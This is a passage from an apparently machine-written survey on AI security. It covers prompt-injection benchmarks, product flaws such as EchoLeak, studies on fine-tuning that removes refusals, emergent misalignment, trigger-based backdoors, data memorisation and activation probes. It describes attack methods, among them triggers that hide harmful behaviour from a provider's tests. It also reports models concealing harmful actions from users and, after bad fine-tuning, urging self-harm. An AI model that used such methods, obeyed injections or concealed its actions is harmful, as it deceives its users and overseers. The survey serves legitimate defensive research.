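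Developers also choose what to disclose. A VentureBeat comparison of the documents for an earlier generation of models found that Anthropic had published attack success rates for repeated attempts, and rates with and without safeguards, while OpenAI and Google had published neither. A later VentureBeat comparison adds that Meta reports results for its separate filters instead of its models. Those filters reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Outside testing is spreading to open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an American developer, lists three Gray Swan exercises on injection and adversarial robustness before release: an automated attacker, the contest benchmark and a public bug bounty.

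### What repeated attempts add up to

When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.2% for a single attempt and, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 2.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵ = 3.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

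The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 6% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of 30, and none succeed in the other 29. The average success rate for one attempt is then 6%/30 = 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success in the weak scenario is 1 − 0.94¹⁵ = 60%, so the average over all 30 is 2.0%, as reported. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but any variation in difficulty has the same effect. Each failure makes it more likely that the attacker is facing a hard scenario, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first.

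A total below the independent estimate is therefore no comfort to the owner of a weak scenario. In the example, an email assistant whose tools and instructions happen to match the weak one is at 60% risk, and the published 0.2% gives its owner no warning. The Claude results on the newer benchmark show the same shortfall:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
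|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, rounding could explain the difference. The pattern is clearest over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

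Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% on the older version of the benchmark to 4.8% on the newer one. The newer version has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It also let Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as they do for customers. Either change could have raised the rate, so the 2.0% figure depended on the attacks and test conditions as well as on the model.

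A similar calculation applies to one email sent to many people. At a success rate of 0.1%, an injection sent to 10,000 assistants would succeed ten times on average. The number will usually be close to ten if the assistants respond independently. But assistants that run the same model with similar instructions will tend to resist or fail together, so the sender may get no successes from most emails and thousands from a rare one.

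### Coding, browsers and full computer use

In the contest, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call ordinary tools such as email, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. The order was different for Fable 5.1 on the benchmark, so no setting is inherently safe and results from one are weak evidence about another. The benchmark success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tools.

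Anthropic also tested its models with more persistent attackers. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, Gray Swan's attack software, which combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario. For browsers, professional testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without added protection against injection and then with it. All the models used step-by-step reasoning.

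| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 9.3% → 2.1% | 2.7% → 0.4% | 0.3% → 0.1% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9% → 12.8% | 90.9% → 18.2% | 19.5% → 15.8% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.3% → 1.5% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 2.6% → 0% | 2.1% → 0% | 0.3% → 0% |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the added protection was a set of probes that inspected tool results and flagged injected instructions before the model acted on them. The browser test also included a classifier that blocked dangerous tool calls, so its zero results reflect the whole product, not just the model.

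The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.9%, compared with 2.7% for the first. Even with the probes switched on, the second attacker found a successful attack in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios. Still, the first row alone would have made Opus 5 look fairly safe.

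Step-by-step reasoning helped protect Sonnet 5 but not Opus 5. Without it, the stronger attacker's success rate doubled to 40.3% against Sonnet 5 and fell slightly, to 84.9%, against Opus 5.

Fable 5.1's weak coding results stem from a filter that passes requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, if they look like dangerous cybersecurity requests. Injections aimed at coding agents often trigger this filter. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A safeguard against misuse had therefore exposed users to injection by sending requests to a more vulnerable model. VentureBeat had already reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged.

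The 2,826 failures are weaker evidence for Fable 5.1 than they seem, because the filter removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and the attacks that reached the model may have been milder. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model's successor, states that most Claude applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

The Decoder reported an earlier browser test in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If 1% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a test of that size would still find no successful attack about 27% of the time. The zero success rates in the newer test are good evidence that Anthropic's browser products stop attacks that worked on Opus 4.7, but not that they would stop attackers who adapt to the current version.

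A developer with many tests to choose from can truthfully put a good result first. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, it reported the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objected that the system card also disclosed, quietly and beneath a reassuring headline, that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. The later tests support the complaint. With the probes on, 34.1% of the stronger coding attacker's attempts succeeded against Fable 5, about twice the rate for Opus 5.

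### Flaws in products people use

Researchers who attack a finished product can look for weaknesses that no benchmark includes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode in which an automatic check replaces requests for the user's permission. According to Heaton (2026) in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Anthropic hired an outside firm to test the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

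When the user asked for a summary of Rehberger's web page, obstacles on the site led the agent to take a series of individually sensible steps, one of which ran the attacker's code. By a strict definition this is hardly a prompt injection, since the agent never followed an instruction from the attacker. The attack is hard to stop because the page contained no harmful orders that a model could be trained to ignore or a detector could find. The small sample makes the exact rate uncertain, but one reliable success shows that the zero did not cover every route into the product.

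The best-known flaw of 2025 was EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. Cross notes that an attacker could use it to extract data without the user clicking on anything. EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, which establishes that the product had a flaw but not that a criminal used it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration showing that agents checking outside software for security problems can fall victim to injections planted in that software. This, too, is evidence of a flaw but not of criminal use.

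Security vendors provide many of the remaining figures, and they have a commercial interest in reporting large ones. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with synthetic attacks modelled on real ones the company has discovered. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and states that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Carbon. Each successful attack is evidence of a vulnerability, regardless of who found it, but the success rate is less informative because the company selected the attacks and sells protection against them.

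Cross cites an estimate by IBM, which also sells security services, that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The average doesn't show how many such breaches occur. It can include only breaches that a victim noticed, traced to an injection and disclosed, and these are probably the larger ones. If small breaches mostly go unnoticed, the true average is lower and breaches are more common than the known cases suggest.

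Some successful attacks probably go unnoticed. If an injected instruction makes an assistant forward last month's invoices, the assistant uses its own account and its normal send function, so the log shows an ordinary email. The user usually reads only the final reply, and in Gray Swan's contest even the most robust models hid the harmful action in roughly a quarter to a half of the cases where they carried it out. Failed attacks leave even less trace, so nobody can calculate the success rate of real attacks from incident reports.

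## Experiments on what fine-tuning with uploaded data does to a model

Fine-tuning experiments are much easier to control than tests of a deployed agent, because researchers choose the training data and can train a second copy of the same model on different data for comparison. They have found five ways uploaded data can do harm. Harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, and even ordinary examples can weaken them. Bad examples of one narrow kind can make the model misbehave in general, and planted examples can give it a hidden behaviour. The model can also memorise private records in the data and later reveal them.

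### Refusals lost to harmful examples

Much of this work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's commercial service, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5. Each model had the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the change.

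| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took only five weight updates on Llama 2. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply in general and had not just memorised a few answers.

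OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not flag any of these examples. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 check them, it identified all 100 as harmful, so a better filter could have caught them. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged a second set of ten examples, which contained nothing offensive and trained the model to put obedience first. That set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 7.3% after three passes through the data and to 87.3% after ten, so an experiment that stopped at three passes would have made the data look almost harmless.

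These models are now old, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing. Two years later, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that harmful fine-tuning could still remove the refusals of commercial models, including GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest model open to fine-tuning. This took less than an hour. Earlier large models were vulnerable too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, in which the refusal rate fell from 100% to about 1%. These results don't show whether the attack would work on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which customers can still fine-tune. But it worked on OpenAI models released years apart, so a provider would need specific evidence before assuming that a newer model is immune.

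### Refusals weakened by ordinary examples

Qi and colleagues also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. These increases are much smaller than those caused by harmful examples, but they can happen to customers who aren't trying to weaken the model.

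Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer open-weight models. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, Dolly, programming requests (Code-Alpaca), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Most versions were low-rank adapters trained on 1,600 examples. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, rose by at least 10 percentage points, as it did in 84 of the 138 versions.

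| Model and method | Harmful compliance before | Versions with weakened refusal | Harmful compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, adapter | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral-8B, adapter | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, adapter | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B, adapter | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
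| Qwen3-14B, adapter | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, adapter | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, adapter | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 40.6–70.8% |

The type of data mattered most. Across the seven models in the main experiment, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 adapter runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The mathematics and medical data changed harmful compliance by only a few points, except that GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Asked how to rob a bank, the Llama model began to give a plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on mathematics. Harmful compliance also rose early. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, it had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training.

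Other studies disagree about how dangerous it is to fine-tune on narrow tasks. *Mimicking User Data* (2024) concluded that well-meaning customers with task-specific data are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident, which fits most of Cao and colleagues' results. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of two models. One was the same version of Llama that complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after Cao and colleagues trained it on mathematics or medicine. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that legal and cybersecurity data made a model easier to attack while its general abilities stayed about the same, so a customer who checks only whether the new model does its job would miss the change.

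Differences in training settings probably explain part of this disagreement. Qi and colleagues found that larger step sizes and smaller batches generally did more damage. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three models trained on Dolly with a step size two and a half times that of Cao and colleagues all became substantially more harmful, including one with 32 billion parameters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models keep more of their safety behaviour if developers leave safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restore them when the model is in use. So some of the measured loss also depends on the prompt researchers choose, though it is hard to see how that could explain a rise from 0.7% to 59%.

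Chance also has a large effect on the results. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, runs that differed only in their seed differed by up to 26 points in harmful compliance. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Dolly with five seeds, and after four passes it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness substantially in every combination of model and dataset they tried, so the increase itself was not due to chance. But one run of each isn't enough to rank two datasets or two protections reliably when the difference between them is small.

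Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the content of the data or from the process of training. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the original answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did far less harm, though the process was the same, so most of the damage must come from whatever was new to the model in the original answers, such as their content or style. This fits the results for Meta-SecAlign, which also worked better with the model's own answers.

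*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers the more specific explanation that when a customer trains a model to stop refusing harmless requests, the training replaces refusals with answers, as harmful fine-tuning does. The researchers built harmless examples that models at first tended to refuse, and training on them made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests.

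The change spread to harmful requests only if the model could not learn a simpler rule. Wang and colleagues compared two harmless datasets that a Llama model initially refused at nearly the same rate, 94% and 91%. In the first, a predictable surface feature triggered the refusals, so the model could learn to ignore that feature and still refuse other requests. After training on this dataset, it failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. After training on the second, which had no such feature, it failed to refuse 69%. Each result comes from one run, and any response without a refusal phrase counts as a failure to refuse, even if it is useless. But neither weakness is likely to explain such a large gap.

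A customer might have good reasons to upload data of this kind. For example, a security company might want its assistant to stop refusing legitimate questions about malware. Wang and colleagues deliberately constructed their examples, so it is still unknown how often real customer data has this effect.

### Agents that complete more tasks, including harmful ones

A company that retrains its email assistant on successful sessions wants it to carry out more tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested how such training affects safety. They fine-tuned several models on harmless examples of web browsing or programming, then gave the models harmless and harmful tasks. Each cell in the table shows the figure before training, followed by the figure after.

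| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Hahm and colleagues describe all of this as misalignment, but the table combines two effects. An agent can fail at a harmful task because it refuses or because it lacks the skill, and training improves its skill. The fall in refusals accounts for about 17 of the 28 points by which harmful completions rose for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 3 of 12 for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful tasks after training than before, yet completed four times as many, because most of its earlier failures on these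 tasks had come from lack of skill. Both effects increase harm, but a developer needs to tell them apart because restoring lost refusals does not fix a model that seldom refused in the first place.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that it complies with harmful requests, but it can also cause emergent misalignment, in which the model behaves badly when nobody has asked it to. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing for the eradication of humanity.

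The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code presented as educational. Neither caused the broad misbehaviour. The second control is more informative because it suggests that flawed code alone is not enough, and that it matters whether the assistant appears to be deceiving an unsuspecting user. The misbehaviour was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

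OpenAI reproduced the result on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a provider to catch by inspecting uploaded data.

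Most later studies used Betley and colleagues' test, which puts a small number of open questions to the model, often just eight. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues built a broader test with 3,202 items on eight kinds of behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded items from the same field as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice that goes on giving bad medical advice has not generalised at all. Their measure compares the rate of bad behaviour before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

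Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the rate has risen by 20 of a possible 50 percentage points, so Δ is 0.4. A Δ of 1 would mean the model always behaves badly after training. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 bad datasets. The table shows averages over the datasets, with the change in general ability in percentage points.

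| Model | Average shift Δ | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
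| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control version on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no shift, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the change, rather than the fine-tuning itself or the test questions.

The differences between models are harder to interpret. The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers have become better at preventing the problem. For Qwen3.8-27B, another possible reason is that the training had less influence, since the model has an unusual architecture and the adapter modified attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral's high figure may be partly due to its loss of ability, since a less capable model gives more wrong answers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one run, and results varied between seeds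 in Cao and colleagues' refusal tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

After fine-tuning on the insecure code that started this research, the eight models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions at an average rate of 0.00, to two decimal places. The broader test still detected a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. In 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on the eight questions, at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A low score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe.

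Several critics question whether the effect is specific to harmful training data. *Position* (2026), a critique by Gupta and colleagues of misalignment research, reports an experiment with two datasets that contained no malicious advice, one expressing unusual aesthetic preferences and the other a taste for toilet humour. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01% in another team's replication with bad code. Rates this low may therefore reflect any odd shift in the training data. The model trained on aesthetic preferences also gave incoherent answers about a quarter of the time, a sign of general damage. The objection is much weaker against large effects measured with matched controls, such as those Domingues and colleagues found.

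Other studies found that the effect depends on details that shouldn't matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped significantly when the researchers changed the format of the data from requests for advice to programming tasks, or the reverse. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data, the model could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The effect is real, but these results give reason to doubt forecasts of how a new dataset will affect a new model.

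Customers' datasets are also rarely bad entirely. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models on three kinds of bad advice, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Five of the six fine-tuned models showed negligible emergent misalignment. The exception was Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, with a rate of 18% (±8 points). Mixing in ordinary data seems to help but does not guarantee safety. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem, so that a model passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a particular context triggered it.

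### Planted examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the absolute number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant proportionally more examples to poison a larger dataset. The paper studied pretraining and fine-tuning separately.

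In a pretraining experiment, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. The experiment does not establish that 250 documents could plant behaviour more dangerous than gibberish.

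In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them and to refuse otherwise. They mixed varying numbers of planted examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones. The amount of harmless data made little difference to how often the attack succeeded, even though a hundred planted examples would be roughly a tenth of the smallest dataset and a thousandth of the largest. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the models still refused, even when given similar-looking phrases, and their general abilities hardly changed.

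A plausible reason is that harmless examples almost never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't make the model unlearn its response to it. Adding more of them therefore dilutes the attack much less than the percentages suggest. A company training the email assistant can't rely on the size of its archive for protection. If an attacker can get a certain number of sessions into the logs, it may not matter much whether the company trains on ten thousand sessions or a million.

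A real attacker may not control the fine-tuning data as precisely as Souly and colleagues did. They included as many ordinary refusals as planted examples, which would have helped the model learn when not to comply. They also note that researchers know less about how an outsider would get examples into a fine-tuning set than about how to plant text on the public web. In a separate pretraining experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the hidden behaviour, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted text.

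Customers can poison their own models to get past a provider's checks. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 refusals without one. On harmful requests without the trigger, the model's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%, but with the trigger it was 63.3%. A provider that tested the model with a standard list of requests would have seen almost nothing wrong. An attacker can also hide a behaviour in weights that other people download. In *All-in-One* (2026), harmless fine-tuning on one dataset switched on such a behaviour, but fine-tuning on another did not.

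### Private records

Fine-tuning can also make a model memorise personal details. Training pushes the model to give a high probability to every token in the dataset, and it can only do that for a phone number by memorising it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which personal details were easier to extract from models after fine-tuning than before. If a business customer orders a version of the email assistant trained on the customer's own archive, anyone who can send messages to that version might be able to recover Anna's number, even without access to the mailbox.

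*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tests this. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on messages from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public, and repeated some messages more often than others. They then gave each model the text that preceded a phone number and let it continue with the most probable tokens. They counted an extraction as successful only if the model reproduced every digit. This criterion leaves little doubt about a success, but it can underestimate the danger. A number counts as safe if it is the model's second most probable continuation, although an attacker who asks for many continuations might well obtain it.

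Attackers who collect many candidates can try to pick out the genuine ones with membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, for example from the probability the model assigns to it. An average result on such a test can hide the risk to particular people, because some records recur more often than others. An email signature may appear hundreds of times in an archive and a password only once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how many times a record must be repeated before extraction begins, and recommends using this measure alongside overall scores. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation increases with an adapter's rank, a measure of its size, and then levels off.

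Removing names and numbers before training helps, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs* cites attacks that reconstructed deleted details accurately from their context. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that a training procedure T produce almost the same range of results whether or not any one record is in the dataset. For any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results:

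Pr[T(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. To satisfy the condition, the training software computes an update for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. No single record can then move the weights far, and the noise hides the small effect it has. The software also keeps a running total of the privacy lost across steps.

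If a model trained without Anna's message would produce her number by chance one time in a million, a budget of ε = 1 ensures that a model trained with the message produces it at most about 2.7 times in a million, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, the limit is e⁸ (about 3,000) times the original chance, or 0.3%. Actual leakage may be far below these limits, but a provider that advertises differential privacy without stating ε guarantees very little, because the limit depends on ε.

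Repetition weakens the guarantee. If ten messages contain Anna's number, the privacy budget for all ten together is 10ε. At ε = 1, the limit rises from 2.7 in a million to e¹⁰ in a million, or about 2.2%. User-level privacy avoids this by treating everything one person contributed as a single unit. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted unique made-up sequences in users' data and then tried to extract them. They recovered far fewer under user-level protection than when the guarantee covered only single records. User-level privacy would still not fully protect Anna if several of her colleagues had her number in their own messages.

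Papers differ on how much training with noise reduces a model's usefulness. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs* says the loss is often substantial and that the extra computation discourages adoption. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reports that pretrained models tolerate the noise well and perform nearly as well as models trained without it. Both can be true because the loss depends on the privacy budget and the task. Noise averages out over many similar examples but can hide a pattern that occurs in only a few. A company that wants its assistant to adopt a general tone should therefore lose less than one that wants it to learn the details of a rare kind of contract.

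### Resistance to prompt injection

If ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, it might also weaken the training that makes a model ignore a stranger's instructions. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tested seven open-weight models before and after fine-tuning them on 54,928 cybersecurity questions and answers. All seven became more vulnerable to every kind of attack tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. The fine-tuned models reached up to 92.5% accuracy on a test of cybersecurity knowledge.

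The drop is large, but it cannot be attributed to fine-tuning in general, because ElZemity and colleagues deliberately included phishing campaigns, working malware and other malicious material in the training set. Their data therefore resembles Qi and colleagues' harmful examples more than a customer's mail archive. The security framework behind the test also uses "prompt injection" broadly enough to include users who try to override a model's rules themselves. Some of the decline may therefore be the familiar loss of refusals, which could occur without making the model equally likely to obey instructions hidden in an email.

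## Studies of what happens inside the model

Tests of behaviour may not show why a model refuses a request. A model that refuses to write a phishing email may have lost the ability to write one, or it may still have the ability but begin its answer with an apology. In the second case, a small change to the model could undo its refusals. Researchers therefore also study activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes for each token. A mid-sized model has a few dozen layers, each with several thousand activations per token.

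Researchers first record the activations for two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as harmful and harmless requests. They then look for a pattern that separates the sets. The simplest pattern is a direction, which is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

Many studies also train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Finally, the researchers change the activations h while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. They can remove the direction or add it with a chosen strength α:

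h′ = h − (d·h)d  or  h′ = h + αd

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction d is then (1, 0), and removing it from the activations (4, 3) leaves (0, 3).

A probe alone can only show a correlation, because it may rely on information that the rest of the network ignores. A successful intervention is stronger evidence because it shows that changing the activations in this way changes the behaviour. However, the unmodified model may still produce the behaviour through a different mechanism.

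### How models represent the source of a text

Ye and colleagues used probes to find that models identify a source largely by its style. They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained the probes to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations with the markers removed or swapped.

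In one conversation, reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 85% on the reasoning probe with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% inside user markers. Across four models, text in a user's style scored 76–88% as user text even inside tool markers, and at most 20% as tool text. Style therefore produces the same internal pattern as the markers.

The probe scores also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the injected commands that scored lowest as user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those that scored highest succeeded 70% of the time. Separately, the researchers gave models fabricated reasoning that argued for answering a harmful request. Rewriting this reasoning to remove its style but keep its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style matters. The evidence that style has its effect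 through the internal role pattern is weaker, because Ye and colleagues varied the text and did not edit the activations.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also represent a command's role correctly. The researchers put the same command into two kinds of user message, one asking the model to carry it out and one asking for a summary of a note that contained it. A probe on the activations just before the answer distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The result held when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training the probe. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

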